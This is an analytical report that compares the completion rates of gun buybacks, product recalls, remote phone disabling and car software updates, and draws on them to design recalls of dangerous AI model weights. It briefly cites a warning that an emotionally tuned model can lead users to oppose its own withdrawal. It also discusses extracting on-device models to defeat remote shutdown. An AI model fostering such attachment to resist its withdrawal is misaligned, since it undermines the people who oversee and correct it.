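Letting people surrender weapons anonymously can work in place of paying them. Britain banned ninja swords in August 2025 after a month-long scheme that paid owners to surrender them. The scheme collected 3,942 weapons, according to the Home Office's *Ninja sword surrender and compensation scheme and extended knife surrender arrangements* (2025). Anonymous bins and a van in three areas, which offered no payment, collected 3,570.

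The Home Office counted 4,020 weapons from members of the public across both schemes. If everything in the bins and the van came from the public, then the public handed in only about 450 of the weapons in the paid scheme, and retailers supplied the rest. The comparison is rough because the bins and the van probably also took other kinds of knife. It still suggests that offering money doesn't always bring in more weapons from the public than letting people stay anonymous.

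### Recent paid schemes

Western Australia held six voluntary buybacks between February 2024 and January 2026, while introducing limits on how many guns a person could own. Owners and dealers surrendered 83,764 guns, according to the Western Australian Government's *Buyback ends with more than 83,000 firearms surrendered* (2026). The number of licensed guns fell by 24%, to about 272,000.

The same state had collected only 1,242 guns in the unpaid amnesty of 2017, but payment doesn't explain all of the difference. The later schemes covered legally owned guns, which were far more numerous, and many owners would soon have had to give some up anyway. The government did not publish how many guns exceeded the new limits, so the share of those guns that was handed in can't be calculated.

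The second and fifth rounds brought in 82% of the total, which means many guns came in only after their owners had passed up at least one earlier offer. The owners may have been waiting for better terms, or the rules may have changed between rounds. When the last round closed, the state government said it was willing to join a national buyback, which gave the remaining owners a reason to expect another offer.

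New South Wales opened its own buyback on 2 November 2026, after a shooting at Bondi Beach killed 15 people in December 2025. Because the guns are registered, the state knows the total against which to measure how many are handed in. The buyback affects up to 274,000 guns and about 50,000 licence holders, according to Albanese, Minns and colleagues (2026), in *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway*.

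Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month of the buyback and applied to hand in another 8,946. The surrendered guns were 0.7% of those affected, or 4% with the applications included.

These figures are a poor measure of owners' willingness to hand in guns, because appointments were limited. *Gun buyback starts before rules are set* (Crosby, 2026) reports that only six police stations took guns in November, with up to four appointments a day each. That allowed about 500 appointments over the month's working days, so owners must have brought in about four guns each. Another 34 stations were due to join in December.

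Owners also have good reasons to wait. The scheme stays open for 12 months, and the limits on ownership are not yet in force, according to the NSW Government's *National Gun Buyback Scheme in NSW*. The government has not decided who may apply to keep more than ten guns. The scheme now pays a fixed A$450 to A$1,000 per gun, but from early 2027 owners of guns worth at least A$3,000 can pay for a valuation and receive up to A$10,000. The government advises those owners not to use the current scheme. Someone with a gun worth A$2,500 can get at most A$1,000 and may wait for a better price or an exemption.

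### Equivalent rules for AI

Each of these rules could apply to AI, but they would mostly reach copies that someone already has on record.

| Rule | AI equivalent | Copies it could reach | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to account for every unit | Developers and download sites trace every recorded download | Files that people downloaded through an account | Copies passed from person to person |
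| Register of owners | Cloud companies and businesses report large deployments | Heavy use on rented or company machines | Small private copies |
| Amnesty | Holders who delete or declare a model by a set date avoid prosecution | Copies whose holders fear the law | Nobody can check that a holder has deleted every copy |
| Use-linked sanction | Cloud accounts or business licences depend on removing the model | Copies on machines that depend on a provider or regulator | Computers at home and disguised derivatives |

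#### Duties on developers and model hubs

A regulator could require a model hub such as Hugging Face to record which accounts downloaded a model, contact them repeatedly and report the result. As with the ten car brands that joined the Takata recall late, the largest benefit might come from extending the duty to companies that would otherwise do nothing, including hubs that host copies and developers who publish derivatives.

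The regulator would have to decide how to count people who don't answer. Suppose 100,000 account holders downloaded a model, 40,000 confirm they deleted it, and 60,000 ignore five emails. Under the Takata definition, the hub could report that it had accounted for all 100,000. The regulator should therefore ask for separate counts of confirmed deletions, closed accounts and people who did not respond.

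The American airbag recall suggests that it also matters who sends the notice. A cloud company bills its customers, as an insurer does, so it may reach people who ignore the developer.

#### Registers of large deployments

A government could require anyone who runs a powerful model above a certain scale to register it, listing the model's name, its derivatives and a person to contact in a recall. Cloud companies could check the entries against their own records.

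The register would have to exist before the recall, since people who want to keep a dangerous model are unlikely to register afterwards. It would also cover only part of the problem. New Zealand's police, for comparison, could account for 95% of one registered class of guns but had no reliable count of the others. For harms that grow with the number of users, registering the largest deployments might be enough.

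#### Amnesties for holders of weights

An amnesty for model weights could require holders to delete the model or let them declare it and keep it under conditions. For instance, a hospital that had built a diagnostic tool on a recalled model might be allowed to run it on an isolated machine until it had a replacement. The 2001 amnesty in New South Wales suggests that many holders would declare if they could. Declarations would help a government monitor the model, but letting holders keep their copies would be a poor response to a model that is dangerous in the hands of a single user, because each declared copy could still leak or be stolen.

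The protection should probably be narrow, as in 2017, so that holders can't keep using the model while they wait for the next extension. A permanent promise not to prosecute people who delete old copies would also make sense, since many will find a forgotten file years later.

Anonymity would reassure people, but officials could not verify an anonymous claim to have deleted a file the way they can count the knives left in an amnesty bin.

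Paying people to delete weights is riskier than paying them to hand in guns, because a scheme that paid for each deleted copy would encourage people to make more. A government could instead pay each holder once, and only those whom a hub had recorded before it announced the scheme. Even then, people might download the next controversial model in the hope of a payment.

#### Sanctions through cloud accounts and business licences

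Cloud companies could suspend customers who keep running a recalled model, which is the closest equivalent to refusing to register a car. A company could search for the model's files by their digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. It would warn the customer, set a deadline and then block the account. But retraining or compressing a model changes the fingerprint, so the company would also have to make customers certify that they had removed any modified versions, and find a way to check.

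Regulators could do the same through licences that businesses already have to renew. A bank or hospital might have to confirm that it no longer uses the model before renewing its licence. Like a car owner, it would have to come to the regulator, and losing the licence would be much worse for it than losing the model.

To match the success of the airbag recall, the government would also need to offer something close to a free repair, such as a safe replacement that works with the customer's existing software. Otherwise, a business that depends on the model would have a reason to hide it or move it to a cloud company abroad.

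Someone who runs the model on a home computer has no account to suspend and no licence to renew. The government would have to rely on ordinary penalties, and the chance of being caught with a copy on a private disk is probably even lower than the chance of being caught with an unregistered gun.

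## Experiments and surveys on payment, notices and attachment

People with model weights on a home computer decide for themselves whether to delete them. Counts of returned cars and guns show the results of similar decisions but rarely the reasons. To find the reasons, researchers have tested recall notices on volunteers, asked owners what they did and why, and studied users who lost an AI model they were fond of.

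### Direct and general notices

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) included an online experiment with 10,013 people in ten EU countries. While participants answered questions about a product they were asked to imagine they owned, such as a washing machine or a toy, a recall notice appeared as an email or a banner advertisement. Those who clicked on it saw the full notice and could continue with the recall or ignore it.

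| Step | Email | Banner |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the first notice | 25% | 17% |
| Continued after reading the full notice | 72% | 31% |
| Both steps | 18% | 5% |

The last row is the product of the first two, which assumes that each person saw the same kind of notice at both steps. On that assumption, the email got more than three times as many people to continue.

Most of the difference arose at the second step, after people had noticed the recall. In the study's discussion groups, a German participant said that an email would mean their own machine was affected, whereas a general notice might be about one that only looked similar.

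US recalls with direct notice had much higher completion rates than those announced by press release (50% against 6%), but perhaps only because the companies that gave direct notice had more motivated customers. In the experiment, people saw different notices about the same products, and the email still did much better. But the ratio was smaller than in the recall records, which suggests that customer motivation may explain part of the gap in those records. Nobody in the experiment had a real product to give up, so its percentages are not forecasts of real completion rates.

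Heiden Associates' *Recall Effectiveness Research* (2003), a literature review for the CPSC, describes a 1981 study with a similar result. It surveyed 850 owners of gas water heaters that might have had a faulty control. Of those who had heard about the recall only through the media, 57% checked their heater, compared with 74% of those who had also received a letter. More than half of the people who hadn't checked said they had received no notice.

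A company can write only to people whose addresses it has, so registration matters too. Since 1993, US manufacturers of child car seats have had to include a postage-paid registration card with each new seat. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) reports that registration rose from 3% to an average of 27% in 1996–2000, and that the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%. If the cards caused the whole increase, they led to roughly one extra repair for every three extra registrations. A developer that collected names from people downloading its weights should likewise expect many of them to ignore its messages.

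In a second experiment, the European Commission found that people were considerably more likely to register a product while buying it than afterwards. This suggests that the best time to ask for a user's name is probably during the download.

### The wording of the notice

Changing a notice's text seems to matter less. The UK's business department, BEIS, showed 3,024 people one of four notices about a washer-dryer that could catch fire (*Insights into product recall effectiveness*, 2020). One notice was standard, and each of the others added a picture of the danger, a clear list of what to do, or a sentence saying that the recall probably affected the reader.

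Between 39% and 44% of each group asked for more information about recalls, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. People who saw the list predicted that they would respond sooner. The picture made people more distressed but no more likely to say they would respond.

In a separate test, the word "voluntary" made people think the product was slightly less dangerous. The European Commission's researchers examined 55 real recall campaigns and found that 35 used terms that could play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "in rare cases".

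The BEIS test may have underestimated the value of good wording, because its participants already had the notice in front of them. People first have to spot a real notice among their other emails, and a striking picture might help with that. The test also measured interest in recalls in general, since no participant had a faulty washer-dryer at home.

### What people do after they hear

People can remove a danger without taking part in a recall. Heiden Associates describe a national survey of hair-dryer owners from around 1980, after companies recalled dryers lined with asbestos. The survey found that 85% of owners had heard about the problem, but only 44% of those checked their dryer. About a fifth of those who checked found asbestos, and 85% of that group, or 27 people, stopped using the dryer. Only five of them accepted the company's remedy, while nine threw the dryer away and 13 kept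 it unused.

If owners of asbestos dryers were as likely as other owners to hear about the problem and check their dryers, about 32% of them (0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85) stopped using the dryer. About 6% took the remedy, and an official completion rate would count only them, although about five times as many had stopped using the dryer. These estimates are rough, and the groups behind them were very small.

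Keeping an unused product, as 13 people did with their dryers, is a bigger problem for AI than it was for asbestos. A dryer in a cupboard harms nobody, but someone who keeps a model on an old hard drive could later run or share it.

In the European Commission's survey, 1,147 people reported how they had responded to a recall of a product they owned. Half contacted the company, 24% kept using the product with extra caution, 13% threw it away, and 13% did nothing. The share who contacted the company ranged from 34% in Bulgaria to 70% in Ireland.

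The researchers asked 153 of the people who had done nothing for their reasons, and allowed more than one answer:

- The product was cheap (25%).
- The recall took too much time or effort (21%).
- They saw no risk in continuing to use it (20%).
- The product would not last long anyway (18%).
- They were using it only for a short time (18%).

Some of these reasons would apply differently to model weights. A refund on a cheap toaster isn't worth claiming, but a low price is no reason to keep a file. The effort involved would probably matter less too, and disbelief in the danger could matter more.

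A programmer might also continue to use a recalled model "with caution", keeping it for routine work but avoiding the task that prompted the recall. That could prevent accidental harm, but someone else could still misuse the copy.

Even parents of small children often don't respond to recalls. In 32 recalls of cribs and pushchairs, which had an average price of $188, only about a quarter of likely users contacted the company, although owners had to do so to get a repair kit.

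A company could switch off connected products remotely instead of relying on owners to act. Participants in the European Commission's discussion groups had mixed views on using this to penalise owners who ignored a recall. They were more willing to accept it in an emergency, such as an overheating phone battery. Some disliked the idea of a company monitoring their home appliances.

### Intentions and behaviour

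People predict that they will cooperate with recalls much more than they do. The European Commission asked another 8,866 people what they would do if a company recalled something they owned, and 85% said they would contact the company, compared with the 50% who said they had done so in a real recall.

If the same ratio held for AI and 80% of holders polled promised to delete a model, about 47% would do it. Even that might be too high, because the 50% is also self-reported. In the BEIS survey, 95% of those affected by a recall of a large household appliance said they had complied, but BEIS puts typical response rates at 10% to 20%. Part of the gap exists because people who never heard about a recall could not report ignoring it.

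People may also exaggerate how much danger influences them. Participants in the Commission's discussion groups said the words "electric shock" would make them stop using a coffee machine at once, while "overheating" might not. In a 1985 telephone survey of 80 Houston households, which Heiden Associates summarise, the severity of the hazard affected whether people said they would take part in an imaginary recall. Records of real recalls do not show a clear effect of severity.

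Polls about surrendering guns could overstate or understate refusal. A gun owner can tell a pollster "I would never hand it in" without penalty, as a protest against the policy, and then comply when the alternative is a criminal record. But someone who seriously plans to keep an illegal gun has a good reason to lie or refuse the interview. A poll of people who run open-weight models would have both problems, so it would be a weak basis for predicting how many would delete the models.

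### Payment and the endowment effect

Paying people to give something up is harder if owning it makes them value it more. People often ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect.

In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave each student in one group a coffee mug and each student in another a chocolate bar, then offered to swap one for the other. In the first group 89% kept the mug, and in the second 90% kept the chocolate. A third group could choose freely between the two, and 56% took the mug. If ownership had made no difference, about 56% of every group should have ended up with a mug.

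The following year Knetsch, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler measured this reluctance in dollars. They gave mugs to half of the students in a class and let the other half make offers. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75. Because the researchers had handed out the mugs at random, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands, but only one to four did in each of four rounds of trading.

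Later experiments showed that the effect depends on the setting. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that many participants had misunderstood the unusual way of setting prices. When they gave people training, paid practice and anonymity, the gap for mugs disappeared. John List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much more willing to swap than beginners. A fixed rule such as "pay double the market price" would therefore be unjustified.

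A buyback at market price can fail even without an endowment effect. Someone who paid $1,000 for a rifle presumably valued it at $1,000 or more, perhaps $2,000. A $1,000 payment therefore fully compensates only the least enthusiastic buyers. A ban changes the calculation because owners can no longer legally use or sell the gun, but they may still think the payment unfair.

BEIS concludes from this research that a recall notice should not present the recall as the loss of a product. For AI, that is another argument for offering holders a safer model in exchange. But Knetsch's students were also offered an exchange, and most of them kept what they had. A replacement would probably need to be clearly better than the old model, or so similar that holders hardly noticed the change. Even then, someone could accept the new model and keep the old one too.

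### Attachment to guns

Experiments with mugs that people have owned for ten minutes are a poor guide to how attached someone is to a grandfather's rifle. Before its 2019 buyback, the New Zealand police drew up 20 profiles of the people they expected to deal with, according to the Office of the Auditor-General. A "reactive confirmer" would do the minimum the law required without being deliberately difficult. A "sentimentalist" had several guns of financial or sentimental value and might be reluctant to part with them. The police adapted their messages to these profiles and also used the profiles to train the assessors who priced the guns.

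The profiles were a planning tool, so they do not show how many owners felt this way. The number of applications to keep a banned gun gives a rough indication. The police received 1,750 applications, at NZ$204 each, or about one for every 20 of the more than 36,000 buyback transactions. Only some of the applicants were sentimental owners. Other owners who were attached to their guns may have handed them in or kept them illegally, and the count excludes them.

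A research company also interviewed 438 people at 19 of the collection events in September 2019. Of these, 93% reported a positive experience and 85% said they would recommend the events to other gun owners. Respectful staff and a simple process may well have encouraged people to come. But everyone interviewed had already decided to take part, so the interviews can't show why others stayed away.

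### Attachment to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of attachment to an AI model is GPT-4o. It had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

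Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The company later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model on 13 February, and it did so despite larger protests than the first time. Business and education customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

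The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the retirement to low demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users no longer had the option. The retirement was not a safety recall. If OpenAI had shown that the model was dangerous, users might have accepted the loss more readily, or they might have disputed the evidence.

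#### What the protesters wanted

Lai analysed 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both.

Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely to demand rights or a say in the decision (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief did not increase in the same way. The way OpenAI removed the model may therefore have turned private disappointment into a campaign, but a correlation between words in posts can't prove this.

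A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), also covers the retirement. It collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used an AI model to classify them. About 40% of the posts with clear enough content gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows the most common reasons, and some posts gave two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
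|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

Of the posts that made a demand, 42% called for access to the model, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and only about 1% called for compensation or a similar remedy. People campaigning to get a model back have little reason to ask for money, but the figures suggest that refunds alone would not have ended the protest.

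These percentages are approximate. Wu has so far checked the AI's classification against a human's only for the reasons, using 200 posts, and agreement was moderate. Both studies sampled people who were protesting and missed those who had quietly switched to GPT-5, so they can't show what share of users were attached to the model. This bias is the opposite of the one in the New Zealand interviews.

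#### Protest and refusal

Because GPT-4o was a hosted model, users could not refuse its removal. They could switch to a competitor or try to persuade OpenAI to reverse the decision. Lai found few posts about switching, perhaps because many users saw their companion as inseparable from that model. So they pressured OpenAI, which restored access in August 2025.

If this kind of resistance leads the provider to restore access to a hosted model, the recall's completion rate may be close to 100% on the first day and much lower a week later. A regulator should measure how long the model stayed offline as well as how many people lost access.

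GPT-4o's admirers petitioned OpenAI over its retirement. If it had been an open-weight model, those with powerful enough computers could have kept running downloaded copies instead. The students who kept their mugs were in a similar position, since they already had the mugs. Attachment to an open-weight model would therefore leave copies in use after its developer retired it.

Attachment could become a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If such a model proved dangerous, the users most attached to it might be the most at risk and the least willing to lose it.

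Longer notice may reduce the anger. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' warning of its retirement. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But a provider can't give 90 days' notice if its model is helping people make weapons.

Some protesters asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. Wu found these requests among 976 posts calling for long-term preservation or independent use of the model. Publishing the weights would have satisfied the most attached users, but nobody, including OpenAI, could then have recalled the model.

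## Records of remote disabling in phones, cars and software

Phone and car makers can often change their products over the internet without the owners' help. These remote recalls are the closest evidence for on-device AI models because the owners have the product, whereas the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o never had a copy of it. Remote recalls usually have much higher completion rates than recalls that require a trip to a shop or garage.

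### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016 and began recalling it two weeks later because batteries were catching fire. Owners could get a refund or a new Note 7 with a different battery. By 27 September the company had recovered about 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016), but many of the owners who returned a phone had exchanged it for a new Note 7.

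Some of the replacement Galaxy Note 7s then caught fire too. In October Samsung stopped making the phone and recalled every unit, offering a refund or a different model. US regulators banned the phone from aircraft after one burned on a Southwest Airlines plane, according to PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned*.

| Date | Latest measure | Phones returned in the US |
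|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2016 | Refund or a new Note 7 | about 60% (first recall only, with South Korea) |
| Early November | Second recall, flight ban | about 85% |
| 9 December | Recall message whenever the screen came on, battery limited to 60% of its charge | more than 93% |
| 11 January 2017 | Update that stopped the phone from charging or connecting to mobile networks | more than 96% |

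About 285,000 phones were still with their owners in November, according to *Samsung says about 85 percent of Note 7s have been returned* (Salvatore F., 2016). With about 85% returned, that implies a total of 1.9 million, so fewer than 133,000 remained in December and fewer than 76,000 in January. The January figure, from *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung* (Mishra, 2017), appears to cover only the United States. Worldwide, customers had returned more than 2.7 million of about 3.06 million phones (88%) by 12 December, and the return rate was lower in South Korea, according to *Over 2.7 million Galaxy Note 7 devices returned* (Farooqui, 2016).

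When Samsung announced the disabling update, it said over 93% of the phones had already been returned. PhoneArena credits the update with raising the return rate from 85% to 96%, but only about three percentage points of that rise came after the announcement. In the five weeks after Samsung announced the pop-up messages and the charging limit, it got back about half of the phones still missing. In the five weeks after it announced the complete block, it got back about two-fifths of those missing at that point, so the harsher measure didn't produce a visible jump in returns. It may still have helped, because the owners left by December were presumably the most reluctant, and T-Mobile didn't plan to send the update until 27 December.

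Return figures also understate the effect of the last update, because a phone that won't charge is out of service even if its owner never returns it. Samsung did not publish how many of the unreturned phones it had disabled.

Samsung could not do this alone, because in the United States the mobile networks distributed its updates. Verizon, the largest, at first refused to send the disabling update. Fortune (2016) reported that Verizon told customers it did not want to leave them unable to reach family or emergency services. Verizon later changed its mind, but in January thousands of its customers were still using the phone. The company said it would redirect all their non-emergency calls to customer service. By then, Samsung had cut off the phone in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to Android Authority's *US Note 7 return rate at 93%*.

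The Note 7's 96% return rate is far above the roughly 50% that US household recalls achieve when the company can write to buyers directly. Nearly everything about the Note 7 recall encouraged returns, including a large refund, frightening news reports and phone companies that could message owners every day. Because these factors operated together, it is unclear from the records how much each contributed.

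The maker of an on-device AI model would have a simpler task in one respect, because it could delete the model without taking back the phone or disabling anything else on it. Verizon's objection would then apply only if people relied on the model in emergencies.

### Cars repaired by software update

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars because Autosteer, part of its Autopilot driver-assistance system, did not do enough to stop drivers from not paying attention to the road. Tesla began sending the remedy, an over-the-air update that cars download themselves, on or about 12 December, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The table compares the result with one other software recall and two Tesla recalls for seat and belt faults, which a technician has to repair. The percentages come from the makers' figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*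 (2026), *Recall Quarterly Report 25V488* (2026), *Recall Quarterly Report 23V488* (2025) and *Recall Quarterly Report 23V130* (2025).

| Quarterly report | Tesla Autopilot (software) | Ford brakes (software) | Tesla seat belts (workshop) | Tesla seat frames (workshop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89.7% | 59.9% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| Second | 94.4% | 71.7% | 53.5% | 54.3% |
| Fourth | 98.1% | 92.1% | 73.7% | 63.3% |
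| Fifth | 98.4% | not yet due | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| Eighth | 98.8% | not yet due | 87.4% | 74.3% |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of software, because the first seat belt report covers a quarter that ended only 18 days after Tesla began notifying owners. A fairer comparison is at 110 days, when Tesla had updated 89.7% of the Autopilot cars and repaired 53.5% of the cars with faulty belts.

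The oldest cars in the Autopilot recall dated from 2012, so NHTSA would usually classify it as a recall of old vehicles, which normally has a completion rate of about one-third. Most of the cars were probably much newer, so the better benchmark is the 84% completion rate for recalls of cars up to three years old. The Autopilot update's rate was 14 percentage points higher at the same stage.

Other Tesla recalls follow the same pattern. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* has 12 that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. Tesla fixed the five largest through software, with completion rates from 96.5% to 99.7% and a combined rate of 98.6% across 1.87 million cars. The lowest of the five rates was for Full Self-Driving Beta, an AI driving system that could behave unsafely at junctions. The seven smaller recalls, including those for belts and seats, had a combined rate of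 85%. NHTSA advises against comparing recalls because parts shortages and the age of the cars affect the rates. Comparing one maker's recalls over a similar period removes some of those differences, and parts shortages are one of the problems that software fixes avoid.

Recalls of newer cars don't always have high completion rates. NHTSA lists 2,515 recalls since 2010 as involving vehicles no more than four years old, and 22% of them had a completion rate below 75%.

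#### Why Ford was slower

Ford recalled 312,120 vehicles in 2025 because they could lose power brake assistance. All were from the 2025 model year, and owners could receive an over-the-air update or visit a dealer, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* (2025). After 131 days Ford had fixed 72%, well below the share Tesla fixed in less time. Ford's rate then rose from 79% to 92% in one quarter, but the reason can't be determined from the figures.

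In February 2026, Ford (2026) announced a much larger recall, with an over-the-air update for about 4.38 million vehicles whose trailer lights and brakes might fail. An early count in *Trailer lighting and brakes may not function/fmvss 108* (2026) puts completion at 16%. Ford may not yet have sent the update to most of the vehicles, so this count doesn't predict the final rate. It does show that a maker that can update a product remotely can't necessarily fix every unit at once.

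These records suggest that a maker with an update system as good as Tesla's might disable an on-device AI model on about 90% of devices within four months and 98% within a year. With a system like Ford's, the figures might be closer to 70% and 90%. Phones connect to the internet more often than many cars, so disabling could go faster in the first few weeks. But some users would try to keep an AI model, whereas car owners have little reason to refuse a safety fix.

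#### The last two per cent

Two years after the Autopilot recall began, 23,728 cars still lacked the update. The number had fallen by 37% during 2025, so some cars connect very late.

Tesla reported none of the two million cars as scrapped, exported or unreachable. Some cars from as far back as 2012 must have left the road, so the rate among cars still in use is probably above 98.8%.

#### An installed update may not remove the danger

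Tesla's Autopilot recall update added more prominent warnings and more checks on the driver's attention, and it could suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. By May 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether these changes were enough, after at least 20 further crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

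The completion rate was above 90% by then, but it measured only how many cars had the new software. The share of actions that work, a term in the formula for completion, could have been much lower than one. An AI company that patches a model's behaviour would be similarly unsure whether the patch worked. Deleting the model is easier to verify, but users lose more than they would with a patch.

Sending the update was also the quickest part of the process. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla agreed to a recall 28 months later, while still disputing NHTSA's analysis, and started the update within about a week. Ford took less than three months to approve a recall after finding its brake fault, partly because its connected vehicles had transmitted the fault code automatically.

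### Vulnerable software that people still download

A maker that publishes a fix but can't install it gets much worse results. Log4j is free software that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a flaw in it, Log4Shell, that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The volunteers who maintain Log4j released a fix within days, and governments around the world told organisations to install it.

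About a quarter of Log4j downloads in 2023 were of vulnerable versions, according to Sonatype, the company that runs the main Java download site. By 2024 the share had fallen to 13%. The old versions had stayed online because deleting them would have broken programs that depended on them. Many of these downloads were probably automatic, since developers often set their tools to fetch a particular version every time they rebuild a program.

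The share of downloads can differ from the share of programs in use, though. In late 2023, the security company Veracode scanned 38,278 applications that used Log4j. It found that 38% had a vulnerable version, but most of these used a much older edition with different flaws. Only 2.8% of all the applications scanned still had Log4Shell itself. That would be an excellent result for a product recall, but Veracode's customers pay to have their software checked and are probably more careful than most.

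The flaw was also hard to find because thousands of other packages included Log4j, so someone could run a vulnerable copy without having heard of Log4j. Organisations could similarly use an AI product without knowing that it was built on a recalled model.

### Removing an app from the store

When a government bans an app, Apple and Google usually remove it from their stores. This withdraws the app from supply, but in most cases the copies people already have continue to work.

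| Case | New installs | Existing users |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, United States | Blocked from 18 January to 13 February 2025 | TikTok cut them off itself for less than a day |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Blocked from late January 2025 | Many could still use the app |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Blocked from 15 February to 28 April 2025 | Could still use the app and website |

TikTok had about 170 million American users when a law took effect that required its Chinese owner to sell it or leave the market. The law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines but did not penalise users. TikTok switched off its American service on the evening of 18 January and restored it the next day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the law. The app stayed out of app stores for nearly four more weeks, but people who already had it could still watch videos. TikTok therefore caused almost all of the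 loss of access through its own servers, while the removal from app stores mainly affected new users and people who had changed phones.

DeepSeek's chatbot app connects users to an AI model on the company's servers in China. Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data after the company said European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads while it corrected its privacy practices, and the regulator only advised existing users to be careful. Neither measure recalled the app, and people anywhere could still download the weights of DeepSeek's open models.

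App store owners can also delete apps that people have already installed. In March 2011 Google removed a group of malicious apps from its Android store and then deleted them remotely from users' phones. About 260,000 devices had downloaded the apps. Apple or Google could therefore probably delete an app containing a dangerous on-device model, but in the TikTok and DeepSeek cases they only stopped distributing the apps.

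### A court-authorised removal

Courts can also let the police delete software from machines whose owners have not agreed or noticed a problem. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted a version of PlugX, a program hackers used to steal files, from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The department attributed this version to hackers working for the Chinese government.

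The French police and the security company Sekoia had taken control of a server from which computers infected with the PlugX malware fetched instructions. PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI confirmed through testing that the command did no other damage, obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and had the server send the command to infected computers in the United States. It told the owners afterwards through their internet providers.

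This recall required nothing from the owners, but its completion rate is unknown because nobody knew how many American computers were infected. Sekoia had seen connections from about 2.5 million internet addresses worldwide over six months, although one machine can use many addresses. The program also spread through USB drives, so an infected drive left in a desk could restart the infection.

A plain file of model weights can't be removed this way, because it doesn't contact a server and has no command to delete itself. A maker that wants those abilities has to build them into the software around the model before it ships.

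### How a maker could disable an on-device model

An ordinary update leaves the model working on any device that never connects. With a licence check, the app needs regular permission from the maker's server, and the model stops if permission doesn't arrive within, say, 30 days. The maker can therefore withdraw the model even if the owner ignores the recall or the device is offline.

Suppose a maker has to disable a model on 10 million devices. In the first month, 97% of them connect to the internet, 98% of those accept the update, and the update works on 99% of those. The update therefore disables the model on 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 94% of the devices and leaves it running on about 590,000. If the model also needs a new licence every 30 days, it will stop on nearly all of the remaining devices, except where someone has defeated the check. But every legitimate user who spends more than a month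 offline, such as a ship's doctor, will also lose the model, even when there is no recall.

A licence check is weak if the weights are an ordinary file that other software can open. Encryption makes the file unusable without a key, which the maker can refuse to supply after a recall, but this works only if the device hasn't kept a copy of the key. Apple offers app developers a system that encrypts their models and fetches the key from its servers the first time the app loads the model. After that the app works offline, so encryption alone doesn't let the developer withdraw a model.

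Secure hardware can protect the key better. Many phones and computers have a separate part of the processor that stores secrets and checks whether approved software is running. The processor can release the key only to the official app, and only while the licence is valid.

#### How well apps protect their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found that 41% of those with AI models stored on the phone did not protect them at all, so anyone could copy the model file from the app. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the protected apps they tested, using fairly simple techniques.

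If the tested apps were typical, someone could extract the model from about 80% of all the apps (0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66). The apps are several years old, and most contained small models for tasks such as recognising faces. Today's language models may be better protected, since their makers have more to lose. But if a model can be extracted, a remote shutdown disables only the official copies, and the extracted ones keep working.

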